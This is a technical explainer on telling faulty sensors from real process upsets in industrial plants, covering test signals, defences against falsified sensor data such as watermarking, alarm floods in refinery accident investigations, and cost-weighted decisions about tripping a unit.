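| Stroke a valve (move it a little and back) | A stuck valve from a false level reading | A brief disturbance, some wear | The flow cools or feeds something that can't tolerate a change, or the valve may stick in its new position |
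| Put the loop in manual | A steady process from one that the controller is holding steady | Somebody has to watch and correct disturbances | The process is unstable without control, or an upset is developing quickly |
| Switch the controller to another instrument | Trouble in the first instrument from trouble in the valve or the process | A second instrument, and a jolt if the two disagree | The second instrument may have failed from the same cause |
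| Send a person to read a local gauge | A real change from an error in the transmitter, wiring or software | Ten minutes or more | The suspected upset could injure that person |

A large enough increase in the setpoint, such as 10 centimetres, shows within minutes whether the reading is frozen. If it is, the controller will keep closing the outlet because the reading never rises, so the test needs a time limit. The test does not detect a constant bias, because the reading rises by 10 centimetres with or without one.

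An error in scale is detectable if the step is large enough. If the liquid is 10% lighter than water, the transmitter shows only nine tenths of each change in level, so lowering the reading by 1 metre removes 11.1 cubic metres from the tank instead of 10. The two flow meters together are usually wrong by about 0.3 cubic metres over an hour, so a discrepancy of 1.1 cubic metres would be noticeable. With a 10-centimetre step, the discrepancy would be only 0.1 cubic metres, too small to distinguish from noise. A large step upward would be dangerous because the liquid would be at 3.3 metres when the reading reached 3.

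Manual control holds the valve still, so fast sensor drift begins to show in the reading. If the reading then falls by 10 centimetres an hour while the flow meters agree, the transmitter may be at fault, but a leak, a flow-meter error or another source of imbalance could also be the cause. A self-heating reactor may allow almost no time for this test, but the tank does, because even a fully blocked outlet would take 45 minutes to raise the water from 2 metres to the trip level.

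Switching to a second transmitter removes the suspect reading from the control loop. If the level then stops oscillating, the first transmitter was probably causing the oscillation. But if the second transmitter reads 2.5 metres when the first reads 2.0, the controller will react to a sudden error of half a metre. Operators avoid this by raising the setpoint to 2.5 metres before they switch and lowering it gradually afterwards.

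A local gauge doesn't depend on the transmitter, the cables or the software, so it is often the best evidence when readings conflict. But it needs maintenance, and the sight glass at Texas City was unreadable. Someone may also have to approach the hazard to read the gauge, so a camera is better if hot caustic is about to overflow.

A test's effects must be acceptable under every explanation that is still possible. At 12:15 in the original example, the level reading has climbed to 2.5 metres and the outlet valve may have jammed. Opening the valve a little more is a reasonable test. If the valve works, the outflow rises and the tank loses some water. If it has jammed, the outflow doesn't change and the operator has lost a minute or two of the 45 before the tank would overflow. Closing the valve would be just as informative, but it would keep more water in a tank that may already be filling.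 Plants need rules about who may authorise such tests.

### The smallest test that settles the question

Engineers can calculate how large a test has to be. In *Auxiliary Signal Design for Failure Detection*, Campbell and Nikoukhah (2004) develop a theory of test inputs, called auxiliary signals, that are small and often brief but still reveal whether a failure has occurred and which kind.

The theory starts with one model of the healthy system and one of the failed system, each with limits on its noise and uncertainty. For a test signal *v*, let *A*₀(*v*) be all the outputs that the healthy system could produce, and *A*₁(*v*) all those that the failed system could produce. Nikoukhah and Campbell, in *Auxiliary Signal Design for Failure Detection in Uncertain Sampled-Data Systems*, call the signal proper if the two sets have nothing in common:

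*A*₀(*v*) ∩ *A*₁(*v*) = ∅.

Any output then rules out at least one of the models. Very large signals would usually achieve this, so the practical task is to find the proper signal with the least energy, measured as the sum of its squared values over the test.

Suppose an operator wants to test whether a tank's outlet valve has stuck. The operator puts the loop in manual and commands an opening that should add 2 cubic metres an hour to the outflow. The level should then fall by 20 centimetres an hour if the valve works and stay constant if it has stuck. If ripples and small disturbances can shift the level by up to 3 centimetres in either case, the possible levels in the two cases overlap until the expected fall exceeds 6 centimetres, which takes 18 minutes. Halving the change in outflow lengthens the test to 36 minutes but halves the signal's energy, so a longer test can be gentler. In practice,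 unmeasured disturbances also build up over time, which limits how small the change can be.

Nikoukhah and colleagues use a separability index, the reciprocal of the size of the smallest proper signal, to measure how easily a test can distinguish the models. A high index means that a small signal is enough, and an index of zero means that no test of this kind can distinguish them. On the tank, the index for a constant bias in the level transmitter is close to zero because moving the valve changes the reading by almost the same amount with or without the bias. Both sets of possible outputs therefore shift together and continue to overlap.

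Designed test signals help most in detecting small faults. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) compared passive monitoring, random movements and calculated movements in a simulated robot. All the methods identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the calculated movements identified the mild ones.

The guarantee depends on the assumed noise limits and on the list of failures. An output that fits neither model shows that something else is wrong. Baldo and colleagues warn that injecting test signals during normal operation can compromise safety and stability. The calculation minimises the signal's energy but does not include the plant's safety limits, which engineers have to add separately.

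### When somebody falsifies the readings

The methods described so far mostly assume that faults are accidental. A transmitter's drift is not adjusted to fit the mass balance, so its error should eventually conflict with another reading. Someone who can alter the data may know the balance and choose false values that satisfy it. Changing several readings together also defeats voting, much as a common-cause failure does.

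*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) tested residual-based detection on models of electricity grids. False measurements close to what the physics allows passed both a classical residual test and a machine-learning one, setting off alarms less often than the tests' nominal false-alarm rates. The machine-learning test missed more of them. The paper concludes that a better detector cannot remove this limit, because the limit comes from how well the false data fit the physical relations. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites work by Albustami and Taha on water systems, where false readings that were consistent with conservation of water also went unnoticed for long periods.

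In experiments on real equipment, false sensor readings have hidden problems from detectors. *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS* (Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra, 2022) describes tests on a scaled-down water distribution plant in Singapore. Recorded normal readings replaced the live ones while water escaped through a valve, and a CUSUM test on the residuals raised no alarm. In *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, Umsonst and Sandberg (2021) used a small laboratory rig with two heaters held near 40 °C. They assumed a worst case in which the intruder knew the rig's model completely. False readings led the controller to heat one element to 58.5 °C without an alarm, although the detector's settings should have produced a false alarm about every 20 seconds. They note that a person looking at the detector's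 output would still have become suspicious.

The detector judged each residual separately. Replacing it with one that averaged recent residuals, at the same nominal false-alarm rate, cut the temperature rise to about a fifth. Integral action made the false readings much easier to detect, but it also increased their effect on the temperature, because the controller kept raising the power to correct an error that did not exist.

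### A secret signal in the commands

One defence is to run the active test continuously. The controller adds a small, secret random signal, called a watermark, to its commands and looks for the signal's effect in the measurements. A replayed recording of yesterday's readings fails the test because it contains the response to yesterday's signal. Satchidanandan and Kumar set out a general version of the method in *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), and Ahmed and colleagues compare it to challenge and response in computer security.

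On the tank, the controller might move the outlet valve up or down by 1 percentage point at random every minute, which changes the outflow by 0.4 cubic metres an hour. A model that receives the actual commands predicts those changes. If the flow readings are genuine, subtracting the prediction removes the watermark, and what remains is noise. If they are false, the residual contains the predicted response with its sign reversed. The program multiplies each residual *r* by the watermark value *e* from *k* steps earlier, where *k* is the delay before the command affects the reading, and checks that

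average of *r*(*t*) × *e*(*t* − *k*) ≈ 0.

If the flow reading normally scatters by 0.2 cubic metres an hour, the missing response would stand out within a few minutes. The level responds much more slowly, because one minute of extra outflow lowers the water by only 0.07 centimetres. With ordinary scatter of 1 centimetre, the same check on the level reading would take more than a day. A watermark that changes less often would affect the level more, though the level controller would cancel part of the effect.

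Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*, compared a watermark test with three residual tests on a wheeled Segway robot. They falsified the data by either adding random noise to the real measurements or replacing them with measurements from a simulated journey that followed the robot's own model. The table gives the share of time steps with an alarm when each test's threshold allowed 1% false alarms.

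| Test | Added noise | Simulated journey |
|---|---|---|
| Single residual | 47% | 0% |
| CUSUM | 51–58% | 0% |
| Weighted average of residuals | 32–39% | 0% |
| Watermark | 100% | 95–100% |

The watermark roughly doubled the robot's average position error, from 2.6 to 5.1 centimetres, but the robot still followed its path. These results come from one robot at a constant speed, with ten runs for each condition. Umsonst and Sandberg got a similar result on the heater after they added secret noise inside the controller. The alarm came almost at once, and the noise barely affected normal control. The heater still reached about 58 °C because nothing in the experiment acted on the alarm.

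There is less evidence on watermarking from process plants. *Holistic Control and Management of Industrial Wireless Processes* reports simulations in which a watermark exposed false readings early enough to prevent connected water tanks from overflowing. In a three-tank example in *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), detection began only at the tenth time step, and stronger watermarks detected more but made control worse. Designing the watermark and the controller together improved detection for the same loss of performance. Using the watermark only some of the time can also reduce that loss. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) mentions a design in which the latest residual determines how likely the controller is to add a watermark. Some equipment cannot use the method in its usual form, and Ahmed and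 colleagues give the example of controls that only switch on and off.

Watermark tests can also flag a real disturbance as tampering. In *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems*, Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues (2017) simulated autonomous vehicles in wind. A test that included a model of the wind could distinguish it from falsified sensor data, but badly designed tests could not.

Accidental faults also make the watermark's result harder to interpret. If the response to the watermark disappears from the tank's flow reading, somebody may have falsified the reading, the meter may have frozen, or the valve may have stuck. A stuck valve is a process upset, and the meter is working correctly. If the response is present, the reading is responding to the plant now, but it can still be wrong, because a transmitter with a constant bias also responds to every movement of the valve.

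### A separate measurement path

A second measurement sent by a separate route can expose a false value immediately. On the tank, this could be a float switch that closes the inlet through its own wiring, or a gauge whose signal never enters the plant network. If the separate gauge disagrees with the network's level reading, something is wrong, even if every reading on the network fits the mass balance. An intruder would have to alter both routes to hide the tampering. The comparison also finds accidental bias, which the watermark misses.

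The separation has to extend all the way to whoever makes the decision. If two transmitters send their readings to an agent through one historian, anyone who can edit the historian can change both. Spare instruments also need regular tests, or they may be broken when needed, as the separate high-level alarm at Texas City was.

*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) combines both defences for a learned controller. A simulated robot arm reaches for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm, using a camera whose images an attacker could replace with old ones. The system adds a random signal to the arm's commands, and a neural network predicts how a compressed version of the image should change. A form of CUSUM accumulates the differences between the predicted and observed changes. Another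 learned policy adjusts the strength of the random signal according to how likely an attack seems.

If the suspicion persists, a supervisor takes over from the learned policy and brings the arm smoothly to rest, using measurements of its position and speed instead of the camera. The design assumes that those measurements are trustworthy and that there is a safe response once the alarm sounds. *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) points out that watermarking only detects an attack, and that the right response, such as replacing a sensor or restarting the system, depends on the circumstances. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a tank with a blocked outlet keeps filling until somebody closes the inlet.

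## Alarm floods and what incident investigations found

The checks described so far mostly deal with one doubtful reading at a time. In a serious upset, dozens of readings can cross their limits within minutes, and each one triggers an alarm. An operator or an agent then has to find the cause while some of the alarms may be coming from faulty instruments.

### How one cause sets off many alarms

An alarm flood is a burst of alarms faster than an operator can handle. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) reviews the usual limits. ISA-18.2, the alarm standard of the International Society of Automation, and several other guides set the threshold at ten alarms in ten minutes. The standard recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users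 Association (EEMUA) describes a rate of 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes after an upset as "hard to cope with", and warns that above 100 the operator will very likely stop using the alarm system.

As CSB points out, 1% of a month is about 7.2 hours, so a plant could meet a monthly target of 1% of time in alarm flood even if one operator spent seven hours of a single shift in a flood.

Alarm floods happen because equipment is connected. Suppose the water tank supplies a smaller vessel, and the tank's outlet valve jams shut at noon. Alarms for low outflow and for high pressure between the pump and the valve sound almost at once. The smaller vessel runs low by about 12:10, and the pump that empties it trips. The tank's high-level alarm sounds at 12:30, when the water reaches 3 metres. At 12:45 the safety system closes the inlet, so the equipment that supplies the tank can no longer discharge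 into it, and alarms start to sound upstream as well. Many instruments also have two limits, high and high-high, so one rising reading can set off two alarms, and a reading that hovers near a limit can set off the same alarm repeatedly.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, the operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is two and a half times the rate at which EEMUA expects operators to stop using the alarm system.

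The outlet valve of a distillation column had closed during the disturbance and failed to reopen, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering the column and could not leave by its normal route, so it escaped into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. There it overfilled a drum and broke a corroded pipe.

The problem was visible in the level of the next column, which was emptying while the column before it filled. That made no sense if the valve between them was open. Like the indicator light at Three Mile Island, the valve signal was poor evidence of flow.

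*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, the HSE, helps explain why nobody made the comparison. The control panel graphics gave no proper overview of the process, and the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The summary also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

The investigators recommended putting balance summaries on the displays, limiting alarms to a number that operators can monitor, and making safety-critical alarms stand out. They also advised that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator responding to an alarm.

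### Toledo, 2022

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two brothers who worked there, Ben and Max Morrissey. The control console for the part of the refinery where the fire occurred had recorded 3,712 alarms in twelve hours, about one every 12 seconds.

The trouble began the evening before with a gauge that measured the water at the bottom of a drum of naphtha, a light, flammable liquid. The refinery had replaced the gauge during maintenance that year. Water would spill into the naphtha line at a reading of 100% on the old gauge but at 69% on the new one, and nobody had told the operators. The reading levelled off at 69% shortly before midnight, while water flowed into the equipment downstream.

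By morning the water had raised the pressure enough to open two relief valves, one of which shook so violently that a drain pipe broke off. Operators shut down the unit that normally took the naphtha and bypassed the gas plant that fed it. But the bypass left an open path from a tower in the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, which supplies the refinery's furnaces and boilers and normally contains only gas. That evening, an abrupt change in the crude oil feed sent far more naphtha into the first drum than its one remaining outlet could handle.

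| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:41 | With the naphtha drum at 89%, an operator opens a valve to send the excess to the gas plant |
| 17:53 | Two high-level alarms sound on the gas plant's tower |
| 18:06 | An operator shelves both alarms, which hides them from the active list for a limited time |
| 18:09 | Naphtha starts to overflow from the tower into the fuel gas drum |
| 18:10 | The fuel gas drum's high-level alarms sound |
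| 18:16 | A control-room operator asks colleagues outside to check the drum |
| 18:30 | A gas detector near the drum passes its alarm limit |
| 18:46 | A cloud of naphtha vapour ignites |
| 19:04 | An operator realises where the naphtha is coming from and closes the valve opened at 17:41 |

The label of the most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes, "High Flow from Coker Gas Plant to Fuel Gas Mix Drum", named both the source of the liquid and its destination. The alarm sounded 22 times in one minute at 18:30. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and suggests that the operators were too overwhelmed to work out why it kept sounding. No one responded to the drum's first high-level alarm while the operators dealt with 55 alarms in the seven minutes after 18:10. Workers outside drained the drum, but naphtha could enter faster than the closed drain system could remove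 it.

The drum's two level gauges, which both covered the bottom 1.8 metres, also disagreed. The radar gauge showed that the liquid had reached the top of that span, while the pressure gauge stopped at about 67%. The refinery had calibrated the pressure gauge for a solution of amine (a chemical used to clean the gas) in water, and naphtha is only about two-thirds as dense. The pressure gauge therefore had a sensor fault, and its high-high alarm never sounded.

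Together, though, the two readings showed what the liquid was. A full span of amine solution would have read about 100% on both gauges, so the pressure gauge's 67% pointed to a much lighter liquid. Several workers told investigators they believed they were draining amine solution, and the brothers may have believed the same when they removed a flange and released the naphtha onto the ground. By then somebody had opened a small valve at the pressure gauge, which made its reading fall to zero and gave the false impression that the drum was emptying.

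CSB recommended automatic controls that prevent overfilling without relying on people, and clear guidance on when to shut a unit down. In 2016, the refinery's planners deleted a safeguard that would have closed the naphtha valve when the gas plant's tower was too full. The board also asked the refinery to judge its alarm system on individual upsets, and asked the International Society of Automation to add targets for single floods to its standard. The console had met BP's flood target in January and February 2022, so monthly figures were a poor guide to how it would perform in a major upset. The refinery has since adopted EEMUA's guidance and now reviews every case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. CSB has closed its alarm recommendation to the refinery.

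### What the order of alarms reveals

If a level alarm sounds and nothing else changes, the instrument is a likely cause, because a real change in level should affect the equipment around it. If alarms spread from one piece of equipment to the next in the direction of flow, the process itself has probably changed. The table compares the jammed valve with a level transmitter whose reading sticks at 3.2 metres while the water is at 2 metres.

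| Event at noon | Alarms, in order |
|---|---|
| Outlet valve jams shut | Low outflow and high pump pressure at once, low level in the smaller vessel at about 12:10, high tank level at 12:30 |
| Transmitter sticks, loop in manual | High tank level at once, then nothing |
| Transmitter sticks, loop in automatic | High tank level at once, high outflow within minutes, low pressure at the pump inlet at about 12:50 |

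The last row is an exception to the simple rule. The controller responds to a false high level reading by opening the outlet fully, the outflow roughly doubles, and the tank runs dry in a little over an hour. The sensor fault has caused a real upset with its own spreading alarms. A program that attributed every spreading sequence to the process would correctly report the danger but misidentify its cause. It might then keep the outlet open because the sensor still read high.

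The direction of each alarm helps tell the faults apart, because a jammed valve makes the outflow low and the stuck transmitter makes it high. The level cannot stay at 3.2 metres while twice as much water leaves as enters, so the mass balance identifies the transmitter as the fault even during an alarm flood.

An isolated alarm can also be real. Every alarm sequence that spreads starts with one or two alarms, and in the jammed-valve case ten minutes pass before the smaller vessel runs low. Some hazards never spread through instrumented equipment. The gas detector at Toledo measured vapour in the open air, so no instrument on a downstream pipe or vessel could confirm its reading, and an agent that discounted isolated alarms would have dismissed the most urgent reading of the evening.

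The first alarm may not mark the first event either, because alarm timing depends on where engineers set the limits. If the tank had no low-outflow alarm, the jammed valve would first be noticed through its effect on the smaller vessel. At Toledo, the water that started the chain of events produced a reading of 69%, which looked normal. Recording when each signal first left its usual range is more informative than recording when it crossed an alarm limit, but it also picks up more noise.

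When a compressor trips, its speed, flow and oil pressure all collapse within seconds, and each sets off an alarm. First-out logging records which signal arrived first, so technicians don't have to guess from a list of alarms with nearly identical times. But that signal may be false. If a faulty oil-pressure sensor tripped the compressor, the log will correctly show that the low-oil-pressure alarm came first, and by the time anyone looks, the real oil pressure may be low too because the machine has stopped.

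### Fewer alarms from the same upset

Engineers usually start with alarm rationalisation, in which they review every alarm, remove those that require no action from the operator, and rank the rest by urgency. Two settings then reduce repeated alarms. A deadband keeps an alarm active until the reading has moved a set distance back from the limit. On the tank, a 5-centimetre deadband means that an alarm at 3 metres clears only at 2.95, so ripples of 1 centimetre can't set it off repeatedly. An on-delay makes the alarm wait before sounding, so that brief spikes don't trigger it. With the outlet blocked, the water rises 1.7 centimetres during a 30-second delay.

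CSB concluded that fuller use of these settings would have made the Toledo flood more manageable and that operators could then have stopped the naphtha. The alarm counts suggest that operators would still have had a lot to sort through. Between 17:30 and 18:45 the console received 765 alarms from 203 different tags, or 102 every ten minutes. The six most frequent alarms accounted for 47.2% of the total. If each of those six had sounded only once, the rate would have dropped to about 55. If every tag had sounded only once, it would have been 27, still well over the flood threshold and in the range that EEMUA calls hard to cope with.

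A further step is to hide alarms that are true but unhelpful. State-based suppression changes or silences alarms according to the operating state, so a pump that is meant to be off does not trigger a low-flow alarm. Other logic replaces a group of related alarms with a single one. After the fire, the refinery's new alarm policy allowed this kind of suppression following a major trip, provided it could not create a hazardous situation.

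### Suppressing the one true alarm

That condition is hard to guarantee because a suppression rule relies on information that may be wrong. On the day of the fire, staff considered the gas plant to be "in bypass", but the tower was still connected and filling with naphtha. A seemingly sensible rule that silenced a bypassed unit's alarms would have hidden the tower's high level and possibly the high flow to the fuel gas drum.

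The operators had deliberately sent naphtha to the gas plant, so they may have expected the high-level alarms at 17:53. Thirteen minutes later, one operator shelved both alarms, and three minutes after that the tower overflowed. The alarms had at first confirmed that the plan was working, but had since become a warning of an accident. A safer design would let an operator silence the first warning but sound a new one if the level kept rising or reached the overflow pipe.

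A configuration error had disabled the gas detector's alarm in the control room, although the horn beside the drum still sounded. The detector's reading was still available on the console, and seven minutes before the ignition it reached the concentration at which the vapour could burn.

An agent that received only the list of active alarms would have missed the gas detector and, after 18:06, the tower's level. It would have seen both if it had also received the measurements behind the alarms and a list of every shelved, suppressed or disabled alarm. The highest count during that evening's shift was 281 alarms in ten minutes. Software can read that many far more easily than a person can, so an agent needs less suppression.

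### Matching past floods and ranking causes

Some programs compare a new flood with recorded ones, often by adapting methods that biologists use to align DNA sequences. A simple program might give one point for each alarm that matches in order and subtract half a point for each stored alarm missing from the new flood. The jammed valve left a stored sequence of low outflow, high pump pressure, low vessel level and high tank level. A new flood with the same alarms except for high pump pressure scores 2.5 against that sequence. It scores 0 against the stored sequence for a stuck transmitter (high tank level, high outflow, low inlet pressure), because it matches the first alarm but lacks the other two. Practical versions also allow alarms that arrive within seconds of each other to match in either order.

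Toledo had a precedent in November 2019. After a loss of steam, operators relieved the same full naphtha drum by opening the same valve. Naphtha overflowed from the same tower through the bypass into the fuel gas drum, where the pressure gauge flatlined at about 65%. A program with that record might have pointed to the valve within minutes. However, the 2019 investigation had traced the event to a frozen blockage elsewhere in the gas plant and recommended only measures to prevent the blockage. Because a matching program returns the diagnosis people recorded for the old flood, it could match the alarm sequence correctly and still return an incomplete diagnosis. A flood with no precedent may also resemble an old one closely enough to produce a misleading match.

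Causal ranking doesn't need a precedent. It uses a map of how the equipment is connected, or a map learned from data, to find the component whose failure would best explain all the alarms. As with the earlier methods, the candidates should include both instrument faults and process failures.

*Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) measured how hard it can be to rank candidate causes, using failures in computer systems rather than a plant. In a banking system, the faulty component was among the candidates in 99% of incidents but had the largest anomaly score in only 8%. Logs from four servers raised flags in 82–87% of fault-free periods, yet the server that wrote them was the cause in only 8–15% of the incidents in which they appeared. The paper recommends telling the language model that makes the diagnosis how often each signal exceeds its limit when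 nothing is wrong.

A plant could apply the same correction to its alarms, but it has to count them during normal operation. Counts taken during the flood at Toledo would have pushed the crucial flow alarm to the bottom of the list because it sounded so often.

### Language models and alarm records

Alarm messages are text, so they are a natural input for a language model. *LMT* (2026) combines a language model with a Bayesian statistical method to infer which alarms cause which others. The language model generates possible links from the wording of the messages, and the Bayesian method evaluates those links against the recorded alarm times. According to the paper, wording offers strong clues about causes and consequences but is rarely enough to determine which of two related alarms caused the other. For example, a "high tank level" alarm could be the cause or the consequence of a "high outflow"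 alarm, depending on whether the controller is responding to a real rise in level or a false one.

Its real-world application used 97 alarms that a production machine generated in one week. The console at Toledo could receive nearly three times as many in ten minutes. The production machine often stops at the first alarm and waits for an operator, so the record is short and problems have little chance to spread. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would separate causes from consequences in a flood.

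Alarm floods are also one reason for building agents that take over some of an operator's work. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) give agents access to alarms, live measurements and a map of the plant's equipment and possible faults, and test them in simulation on a mixing unit and a stirred-tank reactor. The agents start from the output of a fault detector and work out how to recover, so the tests mainly measure whether they can choose a safe action once something else has identified the fault. At Toledo, the operators could have stopped the overflow by closing one valve, and the control was in front of them, but they had not diagnosed the problem.

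## Acting while the cause is in doubt

Operators and agents often have to act before they know why a reading is alarming. The right action depends on how likely each explanation is, how serious each mistake would be and how much time is left.

### Where the guidance comes from

Engineers call this work abnormal situation management. The consultancy ARC describes an abnormal situation as one that the control system can't manage, so an operator has to intervene. The term grew out of efforts to deal with alarm floods. According to *Managing Human Reliability* (2019), published by the control-system maker Honeywell, the company assembled a task force of 25 customers in 1989, and an explosion at a Phillips petrochemical plant that October added urgency. This led to the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, which started in 1994 with $8.1 million from the US government and $8.5 million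 from its members. Automation was part of the plan early on. *Abnormal situation management* (Andow, 1997) lists the consortium's two main activities as work on diagnostic software called AEGIS and audits of working plants.

Much of the consortium's advice is about preparation. Chemical Processing's *Properly Handle Abnormal Situations* describes the consortium's method of ranking procedures by how often people use them, how complex they are and what happens if nobody follows them. Critical procedures are typically complex and rarely used, and ignoring them has serious consequences. Emergency shutdowns usually fit this description. *Guidelines for Managing Abnormal Situations*, a 2023 book that the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) worked on with the consortium, recommends keeping emergency procedures as simple and prescriptive as possible.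 For example, a flip chart that lists actions and phone numbers in order leaves a supervisor with fewer decisions to make under stress.

*What If That "Wrong" Instrument Reading Is Correct?* (AIChE, 2019), a CCPS bulletin for plant workers, advises them to assume first that a doubtful reading is right and try to explain it. They should then compare it with other instruments and look for another way to check it, such as a local gauge, a sight glass or a sample. They should also get help from colleagues and ask what would happen if the reading were true. If the consequences would be serious, they should work out with supervisors and engineers how to prevent an accident in case it is.

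The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Shift Routines and Operating Practices* (1998) also advises staff, in its section on *Response to Indications*, to believe their instruments unless something proves them wrong. Under the guide, operators normally need a supervisor's approval for any non-routine use of the controls, but in an emergency they act first and tell the supervisor once the process is stable. An agent could work the same way, with a short list of protective actions it may take alone and approval required for everything else.

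The evidence for this advice comes mostly from accidents. JPT's *Abnormal-Situation Management in Offshore Operations* (2013) reports that the consortium analysed 32 incident reports for common failures, then ran case studies on shift handovers, alarm floods and overview displays. None of this work compares plants where operators believe alarming readings with plants where they don't. Accident reports also can't show how often an alarming reading is real, because nobody investigates the many occasions when an operator dismisses a false reading and nothing happens. The stronger argument for the advice is that wrongly dismissing a reading usually does far more harm than wrongly believing it.

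### Readings that people had learned to distrust

The AIChE bulletin describes a distillation column at a large US chemical plant. Hours before an explosion that killed 16 people and injured more than 300, technicians saw that a temperature sensor near the bottom of the column read 121 °C instead of the expected 102 °C, and they assumed it had failed. A later simulation showed that damaged trays inside the column could have let nitrobenzene collect there, which would explain the higher temperature, so the sensor was probably right.

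A history of sensor failures makes this mistake more likely. Loss Prevention Bulletin (2023) describes an accident in a hydrocracker, a refinery unit that breaks down heavy oil with hydrogen in reactions that give off heat. Seventeen days before the accident, one spot in the reactor became hotter than the vessel's design temperature. Corrosion had already ruined most of the reactor's temperature sensors, so the operators assumed the high reading was another sensor failure and kept the unit running until the reaction ran out of control.

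The best-known case, the Bhopal gas leak, is less certain. On the night of 2 December 1984, water reacted with about 41 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, in a storage tank at Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary. A relief valve opened and the gas drifted over nearby housing. HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984* puts the deaths at about 2,000 within a short period, with more over the following years. Many accounts attribute the disaster to distrust of the instruments. Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019), for instance, states that operators ignored the tank's pressure gauges because they presumed them faulty.

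Union Carbide's own investigation gave a different explanation. According to the summary in Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), the pressure was 1.1 bar at 22:20 and 1.7 bar at 23:00, with a shift change in between. The new operator thought 1.7 bar was normal because the working range went up to 2.7 bar, and may not have known the earlier figure. These appear to be absolute pressures, so the pressure above atmospheric had risen about fivefold in 40 minutes. The gauge showed 3.1 bar at 00:15 and soon reached the top of its scale, 4.8 bar. HSE also describes the 23:00 reading as higher than normal but within the tank's working pressure, and does not mention a distrusted gauge.

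That doesn't rule out distrust. The Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster* quotes a Union Carbide investigator as saying the team could not promptly interview the people involved, and the company faced billions of dollars in lawsuits. The better-documented mistake is that the operator compared one reading with fixed limits without considering how fast it had changed. A temperature reading might have revealed the reaction, but the plant had disconnected the tank's temperature alarm in June, and nobody recorded the temperature at 23:00.

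### Odds and costs

Suppose a pressure transmitter on a vessel suddenly shows a dangerously high value. Real overpressure occurs 0.1 times a year, and the transmitter fails high 0.02 times a year. On that information alone, the odds are 5 to 1 that the overpressure is real, a probability of 83%.

A nearby temperature sensor hasn't moved. Suppose the temperature stays unchanged in 5% of real events and 95% of sensor failures. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two figures:

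new odds = 5 × 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.26.

Odds of 0.26 to 1 are a probability of 0.26 / 1.26, or about 21%. The transmitter has probably failed.

The decision also depends on the costs. Let a needless trip cost 1 unit and a missed event 50, and let *p* be the probability that the event is real. Ignoring the reading has an expected cost of 50*p*, and tripping has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Tripping is cheaper when

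*p* > 1 / (1 + 50),

or about 2%. At 21%, ignoring the reading costs 10.4 units on average and tripping costs 0.8. The agent should therefore act, even though a sensor fault is nearly four times as likely as a real event. It can report "probable sensor fault" and trip the vessel in the same message without contradicting itself.

All these inputs are estimates, and the 5% is probably the hardest to obtain because real overpressures are rare. The decision here doesn't depend on its exact value, because ignoring the reading would become the better choice only if the temperature stayed unchanged in fewer than about one in 260 real events. But the rate of real events has to match the operating state, since a yearly average may be much too low during a startup.

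If a second independent check of the same strength also pointed to a sensor failure, the probability would fall to 1.4%, and it would be better to keep running. Another temperature sensor in the same spot wouldn't count, because an overpressure that didn't change the first sensor's reading probably wouldn't change the second's either. The threshold also depends on how much worse a missed event would be than a trip. If a missed event could release a toxic cloud over a town and would be 10,000 times as bad as a trip, the threshold would be 0.01%, and even 1.4% would be far too high to keep running.

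The same sum shows what happens when a transmitter becomes unreliable.

| Transmitter fails high | Chance of a real event, from the reading alone | Chance with temperature unchanged | Cheaper choice with temperature unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 times a year | 83% | 21% | Trip |
| 0.2 times a year | 33% | 2.6% | Trip |
| Twice a year | 5% | 0.3% | Keep running |

In the last row, an operator who ignores the reading when the temperature is steady makes the cheaper choice each time but still misses one real event in twenty. The plant can fix this only by repairing the transmitter or adding another measurement, not by adopting a more careful decision rule.

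### Restarts, repeated trips and one more check

The calculation so far gives a needless trip a fixed cost and leaves out the risk of restarting the plant afterwards. Restarts are risky enough that CCPS has a separate book on them, *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode*. Suppose one restart in 50 causes an accident as costly as the missed event. That adds 1 unit to the cost of a needless trip and raises the threshold from 2% to 3.8%. At 21%, ignoring the reading would be cheaper only if about one restart in four ended that badly.

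Repeated trips have a larger effect. If the faulty transmitter trips the plant ten times before anyone repairs it, the needless trips cost 10 units and the threshold rises to 17%, not far below 21%. Staff may also lose patience and disable the trip. Technicians should therefore test the transmitter after the first trip. If they find it has failed, its next high reading will be very weak evidence of a real upset, and the plant needs a working replacement before it restarts.

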